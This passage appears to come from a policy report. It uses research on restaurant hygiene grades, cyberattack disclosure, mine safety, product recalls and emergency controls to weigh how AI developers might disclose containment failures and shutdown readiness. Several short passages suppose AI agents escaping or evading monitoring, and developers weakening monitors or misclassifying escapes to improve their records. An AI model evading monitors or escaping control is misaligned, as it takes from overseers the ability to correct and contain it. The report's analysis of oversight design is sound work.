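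In the simplest unraveling model, the number of competitors doesn't affect whether a firm discloses, but Jin found that disclosure by HMOs varied with it. Counties with more HMOs were more likely to have at least one applicant for accreditation, but a smaller share of their HMOs applied. Jin attributes this to insurers trying to stand out, some by seeking accreditation and others by doing without it. The correlation may not be causal, since local conditions that attract insurers may also affect whether they disclose. An AI developer might similarly let a rival be known for safety and compete on price or capability instead.

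An HMO with excellent scores could have a reason to hide them. Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, points out that good scores may attract sick people, who cost more to insure. A developer that proved it could contain its agents might likewise attract the customers who plan to use those agents in the riskiest ways.

Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could disclose their inspection grades with almost no effort or expense. From October 2011, before starting an unannounced inspection, inspectors asked the manager whether the county should post the letter grade online. The county marked restaurants that declined as "not participating" but still published their violations, so a determined diner could work out the grade. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that restaurants agreed to a grade in only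 58% of inspections. The rate was 66% when the result was an A, 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D.

About half of the restaurants that declined to post would have received an A, so a diner who assumed the worst of them would often have been wrong. Among restaurants with an A, the cleaner ones posted slightly less often than the others (60% versus 67%). Bederson and colleagues attribute this to countersignaling, partly because the A restaurants with better online reviews and inspection histories were the least likely to post. But most of the cleanest restaurants did post, so countersignaling explains only a small part of why restaurants declined. Managers also had to decide before they knew their grade, and some may have declined because they were unsure of it or because the owner was out.

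Restaurants were more selective about showing grades on their premises than online. A research assistant visited 26 restaurants in one neighbourhood. Of these, 21 had agreed to an online grade, but only seven displayed the grade card, and all seven had an A.

### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

A failure to contain an AI system is like a cyberattack in that outsiders seldom see it happen, and the company often decides for itself whether it was serious enough to report. US companies are supposed to tell investors about cyberattacks that are material, meaning important enough to affect an investment decision, but managers have considerable discretion over which ones qualify.

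Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies announced with ones they withheld but outsiders later uncovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% after an announced attack and 3.6% in the month when a withheld one came to light. Amir and colleagues conclude that managers withhold the more severe attacks. They estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance of one.

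The comparison may make the withheld attacks look worse than they were, because investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack. It also omits attacks that never came to light, which no one can count. The result still fits the earlier prediction that a developer will publish an account of a failure when the facts are likely to emerge anyway.

A clear reporting rule seems to affect how managers behave before bad news becomes public. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade shares on their knowledge of an undisclosed attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when the duty depended more on their own judgement. A law that required AI developers to report "serious" incidents, without defining them, would leave the same room for judgement.

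### Did restaurant grades make people healthier?

Los Angeles provides the most famous evidence that compulsory disclosure improves safety. In November 1997, a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within two months, the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to put in their windows. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results.

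Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection scores, tax records of restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned 5% more than they would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials and commentators often cited the fall in illness.

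In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reproduced the 20% result and then collected many more years of data. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the period Jin and Leslie studied. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Illness was already falling when the cards arrived, and it fell just as fast in neighbouring counties that had not changed their rules, including Orange County, which did not grade restaurants at all.

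| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grade cards in 1998, and the cards appeared to work there too.

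Jin and Leslie's statistical model also had a flaw. They used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. The model let food-related and other illnesses follow different trends in Los Angeles but assumed both followed the same trend elsewhere. In fact, food-related admissions were falling across the region while the others were rising. Averaging the two made the comparison area look nearly flat, so the fall in Los Angeles looked exceptional. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the original model gives a fall of about 24%. Allowing separate trends everywhere changes this to a 2% rise, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

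In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, though not compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) found this implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the supposed effect appeared throughout the region in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of Los Angeles County's 20,000 or so restaurants. The decline had also begun in 1994. The outbreak is the better explanation, so the Los Angeles data provide little evidence that grading prevented illness.

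Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. Other studies support the idea that diners respond to grades. In *Digitizing Disclosure* (2018), Dai and Luca worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores online. Signs that users intended to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. In New York, Michah Rothbart and colleagues followed more than 15,000 restaurants for 28 months. Compared with a B, an A raised revenue and made closure less likely, while a C had the opposite effects, according to barfblog's *What a difference a grade makes*.

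The Los Angeles study is also weak evidence that compulsion itself improves hygiene. Some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display the card, and hygiene scores there improved almost as much as in cities that required it. Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have expected the rule to become compulsory, as it soon did in most cities.

### Mines and press releases

Two studies of workplace safety provide better evidence that publicity can prevent harm. Since 2010, US law has required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records in those reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law only put them where investors would see them.

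Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the mines gave up some output for safety. The main weakness of the comparison is that the law followed an explosion that killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Large listed companies may have come under more pressure than other owners after the disaster, even without the law.

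Moving AI developers' existing safety information into investor reports might therefore matter even if it reveals nothing new. A developer's board may pay more attention to a failed drill if the board has to describe it to investors than if the same facts appear in a long system card.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases from the US workplace safety regulator. From 2009, the regulator generally issued one when an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, usually \$40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise similar, so Johnson could compare what happened around each. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press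 release did.

This study has the most convincing design of the field studies, but it covers only penalties near the cutoff, and each additional press release might have less effect if the regulator publicised many more cases. Government inspectors found the violations and the regulator wrote the press releases, while the employers disclosed nothing themselves. The study is therefore stronger evidence for publicising independently discovered failures than for requiring AI developers to write about their own safety.

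Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved because they feared how their workers would respond. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers and engineers, who could leave or refuse to join a company with a bad containment record. Staff may therefore put more pressure on a developer than its chatbot's users could.

### Improving the grade instead of the service

When a grade affects revenue, firms have a reason to raise it by any means available. Los Angeles inspectors score restaurants out of 100, but the card shows only a letter. A restaurant with 89 gets the same B as one with 80, but needs only one more point for an A. Makofske, in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, describes a suspicious cluster of scores at exactly 90. Inspectors can mark some violations as more or less severe. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*,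 examined these decisions for manipulation between 2014 and 2016 and found it likely in 27% of the inspections where the choice of deduction could have changed the grade.

Inspectors may become more lenient as they get to know restaurateurs. *Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections* (2020) covered 336,208 Los Angeles inspections and linked inflated grades to repeated contact between inspectors and restaurateurs. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant gets an A, so the grade hardly helps diners choose. In New York, inspectors disagreed so much that the grades were unreliable, and disputes over grades took up time inspectors could have spent on more serious hazards.

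AI evaluators would find it harder than restaurant inspectors to stay independent of the companies they evaluate. Los Angeles had 493 inspectors and 27,119 restaurants in the decade that study covered, so the county could at least rotate its staff. A regulator of frontier AI would have to send a small group of specialists back to the same few companies, and some of the specialists would probably have worked for those companies or hope to.

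Firms can also improve their results by avoiding difficult cases. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how sick patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed and could protect their records by turning risky patients away. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. Surgeons shifted towards healthier patients, while very sick patients fared worse. Publishing the rates also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall it raised spending and worsened patients' health. The study covers only the first few years, and hospitals and regulators may have adapted later.

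An AI developer judged by how many emergency shutdowns it has could lower that number by refusing dangerous uses of its agents. This might be desirable, unlike refusing to operate on a sick patient. But the developer could also make its monitors less sensitive, or classify an agent's escape as an ordinary software fault. Either of these changes would improve the published record while putting people in more danger. A developer judged by its drills could rehearse only the scenarios it expected to pass.

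### Do mandates mostly fail?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think these failures are typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that a mandate works only if lawmakers identify the right information, firms present it clearly, and ordinary people notice it, read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. People usually have too little time or expertise to do this, and they face many other disclosures. Lawmakers keep passing mandates anyway, because they cost the government little and provoke less opposition than rules about what firms may do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that a useless mandate can take the place of a rule that would have protected people.

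Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil gave a more hopeful account in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They accept that many mandates fail but attribute success and failure to design. They argue that disclosure works when the information becomes part of how people already make decisions, and when firms notice the change in behaviour and respond. Their model case was the Los Angeles grade card, which diners could understand at a glance as they chose where to eat. Ho and colleagues point out that the book relied only on the Los Angeles evidence for this example. The example still shows that a simple grade can influence customers, but because the fall in illness is now in doubt, it no longer shows that the grade protects them.

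Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is strongest against documents written for consumers, such as loan agreements and privacy policies. It applies less to the mining and workplace studies, where it was enough for investors, managers and workers to read the disclosures. Chile's warning labels helped even shoppers who ignored them, because manufacturers changed their recipes. A long public document about how a developer would contain its models would probably fail in the way Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe if it were meant to guide chatbot users. It could still work if it gave a regulator, a bank's security team or the developer's own engineers grounds to demand improvements.

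### Whether shutdown readiness could be graded

The more successful mandates used simple measures, such as a count of violations or the amount of sugar in a cereal. Independent inspectors or laboratories could check the figures, and the people who received the information could act on it. Shutdown controls meet these conditions to different degrees.

Controls over customers' access come closest. A regulator could order a test and measure how long the developer takes to cut off an account or withdraw a model from all users. Customers could confirm the result themselves and act on it.

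Containment inside the company is much harder to quantify. The time needed to halt a misbehaving agent depends mostly on how quickly someone notices the misbehavior, and a drill that staff expect doesn't test this. A better measure might be the share of hidden attacks that monitoring catches, as in Anthropic's 40 simulated attacks. But the score would depend on which attacks the evaluators chose, and developers would soon tune their monitors to any set that stayed in use.

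Inspection of AI developers is further behind. Restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced and look wherever they like, whereas after the July breach OpenAI chose which week its outside investigators examined. A containment grade would be hard to trust unless evaluators could choose their own scenarios and run them without warning the staff on duty.

Large customers, investors and employees could respond to a poor grade, but many possible victims of an escaped agent are not customers. A regulator would have to act for them, and would need the power to order improvements as well as publish results.

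Nobody would know for a long time whether a better shutdown grade meant fewer disasters. Researchers studying Los Angeles had about 1,700 confirmed salmonella cases a year and neighbouring counties for comparison, yet they took more than 15 years to discover that the best-known result was probably wrong. Serious containment failures are much rarer, and only a few companies could have one, so a regulator would have to judge a shutdown grade mainly by how closely the test resembled a real emergency.

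## When firms recall defective products, and what it costs them

Serious AI containment failures are rare, but manufacturers have recalled cars, toys and other goods thousands of times. A firm that recalls a product warns the public that the product is dangerous and starts removing it from use, much as a developer does when it withdraws a model for safety reasons. Researchers can also observe what happens to the firm's sales and share price, and sometimes how long it waited before announcing the recall.

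### How US recalls start

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees car recalls in the United States, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of toys, appliances and many other household goods. Both agencies rely heavily on firms to report their own defects. The car rules below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) and eCFR's *Civil and Criminal Penalties* (2026). The consumer rules come from CPSC guidance, and the fines come from the *CAP Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Peter Welch's office.

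| | Cars | Consumer products |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers |
| Deadline | Five working days after determining that a defect affects safety | 24 hours after obtaining reportable information |
| Maximum fine per violation | \$27,874 | \$120,000 |
| Maximum for a related series of violations | \$139.4 million | \$17.15 million |

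The deadlines start at different moments. A toy maker must report once it has information from which someone could reasonably conclude that a serious hazard exists, even if nobody has been hurt. If it is unsure, it can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. A carmaker's five days begin only when the company or NHTSA determines that the defect affects safety, so a carmaker can delay the deadline by taking longer to decide. A law that required AI developers to report only confirmed containment failures would give them the same incentive to delay.

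The CPSC also makes reporting less risky for firms. It generally keeps reports confidential unless it takes legal action, reaches a settlement, publishes a safety finding or gets the firm's consent. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a firm can deny in its report that the product is defective. Many reports lead to no corrective action.

Fines stop growing once a firm reaches the limit for a related series of violations. Each defective car can count as a separate violation, so a carmaker reaches the limit with about 5,000 cars. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has imposed fines above \$15 million for late reporting at least five times since 2023, according to *CPSC Compliance*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), a campaign group, calls even the maximum fine "simply the cost of doing business" for a large company. The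 *CAP Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill from August 2026, would remove the limit and raise the basic fine per violation from \$100,000 (before inflation adjustments) to \$250,000.

### What shareholders lose

A recall can cost a firm much more than fines and repairs. Economists estimate the total with an event study, which compares the change in the firm's share price after the announcement with the change expected from the wider market's movements. Suppose the shares of a \$10 billion firm usually move in line with the market. If they fall 2% on the day of the announcement while the market rises 1%, the recall appears to have cost shareholders 3%, or \$300 million. If repairs account for \$100 million, the other \$200 million reflects other costs investors expect, such as lawsuits and lost sales.

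Jarrell and Peltzman used this method in 1985 and found that shareholders lost about twelve times a recall's direct cost. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the question for cars in 1988 and found no statistically significant loss. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, list six studies of recalls and share prices, and only the 1988 paper found no significant fall. *Product recalls and security prices* later covered 1,460 US recalls from 1990 to 2014 and found significant losses when firms announced the recalls, but not over the following period.

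Recalls therefore seem to hurt shareholders on average, but the size of the loss is uncertain, especially for cars. Part of the loss reflects the defect rather than the recall, because investors usually learn about both together and would have marked the shares down for the defect however they heard of it. A firm deciding whether to disclose a defect has to compare the loss from admitting it now with the loss from someone else exposing it later, multiplied by the chance that anyone will. An event study measures only the loss from admitting it.

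### When one firm's recall hurts the others

In 2007 the CPSC announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the toy recalls involved lead, and almost all the toys with too much lead came from China. Stores took recalled toys off their shelves immediately, so any later change in sales reflected what shoppers inferred about toys that hadn't been recalled.

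Freedman and colleagues examined sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer toys at Christmas 2007 than in earlier years. Sales of the type of toy a manufacturer had recalled were about 30% lower relative to its other toys. But its other toys did better than those of manufacturers with no recalls. Mattel had 12 recalls, yet its Christmas sales fell by only 18% after adjusting for sales earlier in the year, compared with 25% for the whole market. It sold so many kinds of toy that parents who avoided one of its products could easily end up buying another.

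Shoppers also distinguished between similar and dissimilar toys. In June 2007, RC2 recalled 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine toys because of lead paint. Its adjusted Christmas sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%, and other companies' fell by 42.9%. But when Mattel recalled Dora the Explorer figures, rivals' sales of other kinds of Dora toys, such as umbrellas and toy kitchens, rose by more than 40%. Shoppers had little reason to associate these toys with painted figures.

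From 22 May to the end of 2007, shares of toy makers with recalls lost 25.6% of their value, while shares of those without recalls lost 7.6%. But in the two days after a recall announcement, the recalling firm's shares did on average only 0.09 percentage points worse than expected, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Freedman and colleagues concluded that investors had gradually come to see a problem with the whole industry. An event study of the individual announcements would have missed almost all of the decline, so a finding of no loss, like the one from 1988, does not prove that recalls were harmless to shareholders.

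By contrast, competitors' shares rose briefly after the 1,460 recalls in *Product recalls and security prices*. The effect may depend on whether investors blame one firm's mistake or a practice that its competitors share, such as having toys painted in the same country. If an AI agent evaded a kind of monitoring that every developer uses, they could all lose business when the news came out, but if it escaped because one company had forgotten to turn its monitors on, rivals would probably gain customers. Developers would then have more to lose from admitting their own mistakes than from admitting a shared weakness, although the whole industry would have a reason not to disclose the latter.

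A developer's size could matter too. Google earns most of its money from products other than AI models, so it could absorb the loss of one model much as Mattel absorbed its recalls. Companies that depend on a single family of models have no comparable revenue to offset such a loss.

### Which defects firms admit

In *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, Rupp and Taylor (2002) studied recalls by the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998. Manufacturers were more likely to start a recall themselves if it was inexpensive. The regulator, NHTSA, tended to start recalls that were larger but less hazardous, which suggests that carmakers did not simply hide their most dangerous defects. NHTSA also tended to start recalls involving older models or financially weak firms.

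Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang's model in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (2020) predicts something similar. A manufacturer sees an imperfect sign of a defect and decides whether to tell the regulator, which then decides whether to investigate. If the manufacturer says nothing, the regulator may still learn of the defect later from customers' complaints. The manufacturer has a reason to conceal a defect that probably exists but would do only moderate harm, because it has a good chance of not being caught.

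The model also covers both public and confidential investigations. NHTSA announces its investigations while they are under way, whereas its British counterpart tells consumers only if it concludes that there is a defect. In an invented example that ignores the cost of the recall itself, an announced investigation would cost a carmaker \$300 million in lost sales. If the defect is real, the regulator has a 50% chance of finding it, and a cover-up would then add \$1 billion in penalties and claims. Reporting is therefore cheaper on average only if the defect is more than 60% likely to exist. If the investigation is confidential, the carmaker does not lose those sales by reporting and has much less reason to hide a possible defect.

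For this reason, Cho and colleagues predict that public investigations will lead manufacturers to conceal some seriously harmful defects that they are unsure about. In the model, announcing investigations makes society better off only when the defect is likely and the expected harm and recall cost are both very high. Cho and colleagues note that the best-known recent cover-ups came to light in the United States and not in Britain, but this is weak evidence for the prediction because the American car market is so much larger. The prediction is consistent with Ding's separate result that a confidential channel makes AI developers more willing to report dangers.

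### Whether it pays to recall early

A 2017 study of car recalls by Meike Eilert, Satish Jayachandran and colleagues found that the longer a company waited to issue a recall, the worse its shares did (described in Vath, *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*, 2017). To the researchers' surprise, companies took longer to recall cars with more severe problems. Companies with more reputable brands acted faster.

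Jayachandran suggested two explanations for the delays. Severe problems can take longer to diagnose and fix, which is a good reason to wait. Employees also don't want to admit a severe problem, so they communicate badly about it. Some of the extra loss after a slow recall may therefore reflect the severity of the defect rather than investors' anger at the delay.

Chen, Ganesan and Liu reported in 2009 that investors responded worse to firms that handled a recall proactively. They argue that investors take a swift response as a sign that the firm expects large losses and had no choice but to act. This is the clearest evidence from real markets that an emergency measure can signal danger. The two findings may be compatible. A sudden recall could alarm investors who had not heard of a problem, while those who already knew about one could lose patience with a firm that did nothing.

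Buyers and investors may also reward different timing. *Recall Campaign Timing* (2025), which used NHTSA data from 2010 to 2015, found that firms benefited from waiting until competitors had announced their recalls, but that each further delay helped less. Going first helped sales, and taking a long time to resolve the problem was harmful. *Before It's Too Late* combined a model with car industry data and found that firms are more inclined to delay a recall when they notice the defect early and when media coverage would do more damage to sales. An early discovery leaves more future sales at risk. AI developers may feel the same pressure just after a launch, when most of a model's revenue is still to come and withdrawing it would do the most good.

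### Hiding among other recalls

Carmakers may also time a recall so that another firm takes most of the blame. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) analysed 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013 with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes another more likely. It classified 73% of them as part of a cluster. A typical cluster formed after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with about 7.6 recalls after the first.

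The first recall in a cluster led to a stock market penalty up to 67% larger than the penalty for later recalls. Among the companies that followed, those that announced quickly had smaller penalties than those that announced near the end. The penalty for going first also grew with the time since the last cluster, which gave carmakers a growing incentive to wait for another company to announce first.

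The recalls averaged one every six days over the whole period, so an ordinary stretch of 34 days would contain about six. A Hawkes process is meant to separate such coincidences from recalls that set off others, but recalls can also cluster for innocent reasons. Several carmakers may buy the same faulty part, or one company's recall may prompt engineers elsewhere to check their own cars. The share price results suggest that carmakers had a motive to wait, but do not show that any particular company did. The same uncertainty applies to the run of AI incident disclosures in summer 2026.

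Regulators can expose deliberate waiting by asking when the firm first knew of the defect. The Food and Drug Administration requires makers of drugs and medical devices to give the date they became aware of a defect, according to Roddel's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (2021). Kaitlin Wowak, one of the researchers on the clustering study, recommends the same for cars. NHTSA already requires a chronology of the events behind the decision, including when the company received warranty claims and field reports, but which event should have alerted the company remains open to dispute.

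### The General Motors ignition switch

The US government later found that General Motors (GM) had known by 2004 that some of its cars had a faulty ignition switch. The switch could turn off the engine while the car was moving and prevent the airbags from inflating. As Cho and colleagues recount, GM did not report the problem to NHTSA or recall the cars at the time. It recalled 2.6 million of them in 2014. By August 2015, the fault was known to have caused 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

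NHTSA missed the defect as well. After complaints from drivers, it considered opening a formal investigation in 2007 and again in 2010. Both times it decided there was no clear trend and that an investigation would take too long and cost too much. Around then, its defects office had 57 employees to handle about 35,000 complaints a year, or more than 600 each.

GM set aside \$625 million for damages and paid \$900 million to settle a criminal charge. Toyota also knew in 2007 about a defect that made cars accelerate unexpectedly, and it paid \$1.2 billion. For a defect in 2.6 million cars, the 2026 limit on civil fines would be only \$54 per car. Prosecution is a much larger threat, but GM wasn't prosecuted until a decade after it learned of the fault.

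A defect can go unreported in a large company without anyone ordering a cover-up, because engineers may know about a fault and lawyers about the crashes without either group connecting the two. Under NHTSA's penalty rules, the agency can treat a company as knowing whatever each of its employees knows when it sets a fine, even if they never told one another or the person in charge. Under such a rule, an AI developer could not excuse a late report by showing that the engineer who saw an alert had failed to pass it on.

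Anyone who files a misleading report, or fails to file one, can avoid criminal penalties under the reporting law by correcting the violation within 30 days. This safe harbour could help an employee who discovers a mistake made last month, but not one who has known of a danger for years without reporting it. It also excludes people who knew that the violation would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury.

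### The defects that nobody admits

Recall records leave out every defect that a firm hid. Suppose ten firms each find a defect. Four expect a recall to cost 1% of their value and recall the product, while the other six expect to lose 5% and hide the defect. A researcher would see an average loss of 1% and conclude that recalls cost firms little, but the average would have been 3.4% if all ten had recalled their products. The evidence on withheld cyberattacks suggests the same bias. Recall records could instead overstate the average cost if firms mostly recall products when the danger is too great to conceal, as Rupp and Taylor's results suggest they sometimes do.

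The number of recalls is just as hard to interpret, because a carmaker with many recalls may build bad cars or be unusually willing to admit faults. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert) followed 27 makes of car from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and recalls later. On its own, the drop in recalls could have meant that carmakers were concealing more faults, but the drop in injuries suggests that they learned from the experience. Outsiders comparing AI developers would likewise need a measure of harm that does not depend on the developers' own reports.

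### Recalling a car and withdrawing a model

A car recall is slow because owners must bring in their cars, and some never do. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described several obstacles that lower completion rates. An AI developer that hosts its own model and has not published the weights can withdraw it from every customer within minutes, without their cooperation.

The costs also fall on different people. A carmaker pays to repair recalled cars, and most owners can keep driving until the repair. A developer that withdraws a model has nothing to collect or rebuild, but it loses revenue, and every customer who depends on the model loses the service at once. An AI developer may therefore hesitate because of the cost of the interruption, whereas a carmaker may hesitate because of the repair bill. Reverting to an older model makes the interruption less costly if the older model doesn't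 have the same defect.

A carmaker usually cannot replace a faulty switch in millions of cars without telling their owners. An AI developer can change a filter, retrain a model or tighten its monitoring on its own servers, and customers may not notice. This makes quick repairs easier, but it also lets the developer fix a problem without admitting that it existed. A law modelled on car recalls would miss many AI defects if it applied only when a developer withdrew a product. To catch the others, it would have to require developers to report a danger when they discovered it, even if the repair was quick and did not interrupt service.

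## Emergency controls in other industries

An emergency control is useful only if a firm installs it in advance, whereas a carmaker can plan a recall after a defect appears. Firms might leave out an emergency control because it makes their product look dangerous or because it costs money. Offshore drilling, smartphones, nuclear power, elevators and electronic trading each have a history that bears on this choice. These cases are hand-picked, and most became famous through a disaster or a commercial success, so they can reveal motives in particular industries but not how common those motives are.

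### Acoustic triggers on drilling rigs

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed that can seal an oil well if oil or gas surges up it. A rig's crew normally controls it through cables and hoses. An acoustic trigger is a backup that sends commands through the water as sound, so it can still work if the rig loses those connections. According to the environmental group Bellona, Norway and Brazil required the triggers, and almost every Norwegian rig had carried one since 1993. US rules did not require them, and the Deepwater Horizon had none when it exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010.

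US regulators had considered requiring acoustic triggers or other backups since at least 2000, and the industry had argued against acoustic triggers. *Department of Interior Agency Said No to Backup Safety Valve, in 2003* (rockdem, 2010), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, quotes a report for the regulator that advised against the triggers because they "tend to be very costly".

Industry officials put the price of a trigger at about \$500,000, less than 0.1% of the \$560 million it would cost to replace the rig. BP was soon spending \$500,000 on the spill every two hours. If a blowout cost a company a hypothetical \$1 billion, triggers would pay for themselves by preventing one blowout for every 2,000 rigs that had them. The price would be a good reason to refuse a trigger only if the trigger added little to the other backups or if the company expected outsiders to bear most of the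 damage.

Acoustic triggers also raised technical doubts. WEST Engineering Services' *Evaluation of Secondary Intervention Methods in Well Control* (2003), a study for the US regulator, reviewed the backups on 20 new or upgraded rigs. It concluded that a good backup should start automatically when the preventer loses electrical and hydraulic power, and should work despite noise or a plume of mud. An acoustic trigger seems to compare badly on both counts, because someone has to activate it and it relies on a sound signal. For rigs with electronically controlled preventers, the study recommended a "deadman" system, which closes the well automatically when it loses contact with the rig.

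An acoustic trigger might not have prevented the 2010 spill. By 1 May, Bud's Offshore Energy's *Reader Input* (2010) was already suggesting that its absence no longer seemed significant. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian risk-management company, later examined the preventer for federal investigators. Covering the study, gCaptain noted that new US rules required more tests of preventers, but not on bent or off-centre pipe. An acoustic trigger would have operated the same blades, so it could not have helped if they could not cut the pipe.

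Installing an emergency trigger would have alarmed few of the drilling companies' customers, because drivers do not know which rig produced their petrol. Cost and doubts about effectiveness better explain the resistance to installing one. But these are the reasons people gave to regulators, and executives may have had others.

### Locks for stolen phones

A smartphone kill switch lets the owner of a stolen phone disable it remotely, so thieves have less to gain from taking it. San Francisco police counted 2,400 phone thefts in 2013, 23% more than the year before, according to Fortune's *Is a mandatory kill switch the solution to smartphone theft* (2014). The city's district attorney, George Gascón, sponsored a California bill to require the switches, with fines of up to \$2,500 per phone. Legislators rejected it at first, but it became law in August 2014. The law covered phones made from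 July 2015 and let owners turn the switch off, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's New Kill Switch Law Targets Smartphone Thieves* (2014).

An industry coalition wrote a letter of concern about California's smartphone kill-switch bill. After it passed, manufacturers indicated that most phones sold in the United States would meet the state's standard, according to CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015). One state's rule was therefore enough to change the national market. Minnesota also passed a law in 2014. Sullivan's *Smartphone Kill Switch Is Here* notes that, unlike California's, it did not require the switch to be on by default.

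The default setting matters because a thief often cannot tell whether a phone's owner has turned on the kill switch. Suppose, with invented prices, that a thief can sell a working phone for \$200 and a disabled one for \$20. If 30% of owners use the switch, a stolen phone is worth \$146 on average. If 90% use it, the value falls to \$38, which makes even owners who don't use it safer. A phone maker has little reason to consider the benefit to other companies' customers, so it may do less than it should to get people to use the switch.

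Apple introduced its lock before either law took effect, first as an option and then, in September 2014, as the default. According to eWeek, Consumer Reports estimated that phone thefts nationwide rose from 1.6 million in 2012 to 3.1 million in 2013, then fell to 2.1 million in 2014. Apple's lock is a more likely cause of the fall than the law, which did not yet apply to any phones. eWeek nonetheless presented the fall as early evidence that the law was working. The estimates may also be unreliable, since they nearly double in one year and drop by a third in the next.

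Comparing brands provides better evidence. The Verge Today's *Why governments are scrambling to pass smartphone killswitch laws* reports that iPhone robberies in San Francisco fell by 38% in the first five months of 2014, while robberies of Samsung phones, which had no built-in lock until April, increased. Some thieves may have switched brands, so phone robberies overall probably fell by a smaller percentage.

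Gascón later credited the law with halving San Francisco's phone thefts since 2013, according to MacSurfer's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*. But he had sponsored the law, and much of that period came before it took effect. Tom's Guide's *California Kill-Switch Law Based on Garbage Research* criticized the evidence behind the bill.

Customers already knew that thieves stole phones, so they were unlikely to conclude from Apple's lock that iPhones were more dangerous than other phones. The reason some manufacturers waited is less clear. The lock was mostly software, so it was probably cheap to supply, but there is no good evidence that manufacturers feared alarming customers.

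### Tablets near nuclear plants

A nuclear accident can release radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid and can cause cancer. Potassium iodide tablets fill the thyroid with harmless iodine, but people need to take them before or soon after exposure. US drug regulators announced in December 1978 that the tablets were safe and effective, according to *The Nuclear Power Industry's Historic Delay for Civilian Protection*, a chronology by the anti-nuclear group NIRS. Three months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and an official had to place an emergency order for 250,000 doses. Probe International's *Residents near nuclear plants may get cancer prevention pills* (2001) says the tablets took six days to arrive, too late to do any good.

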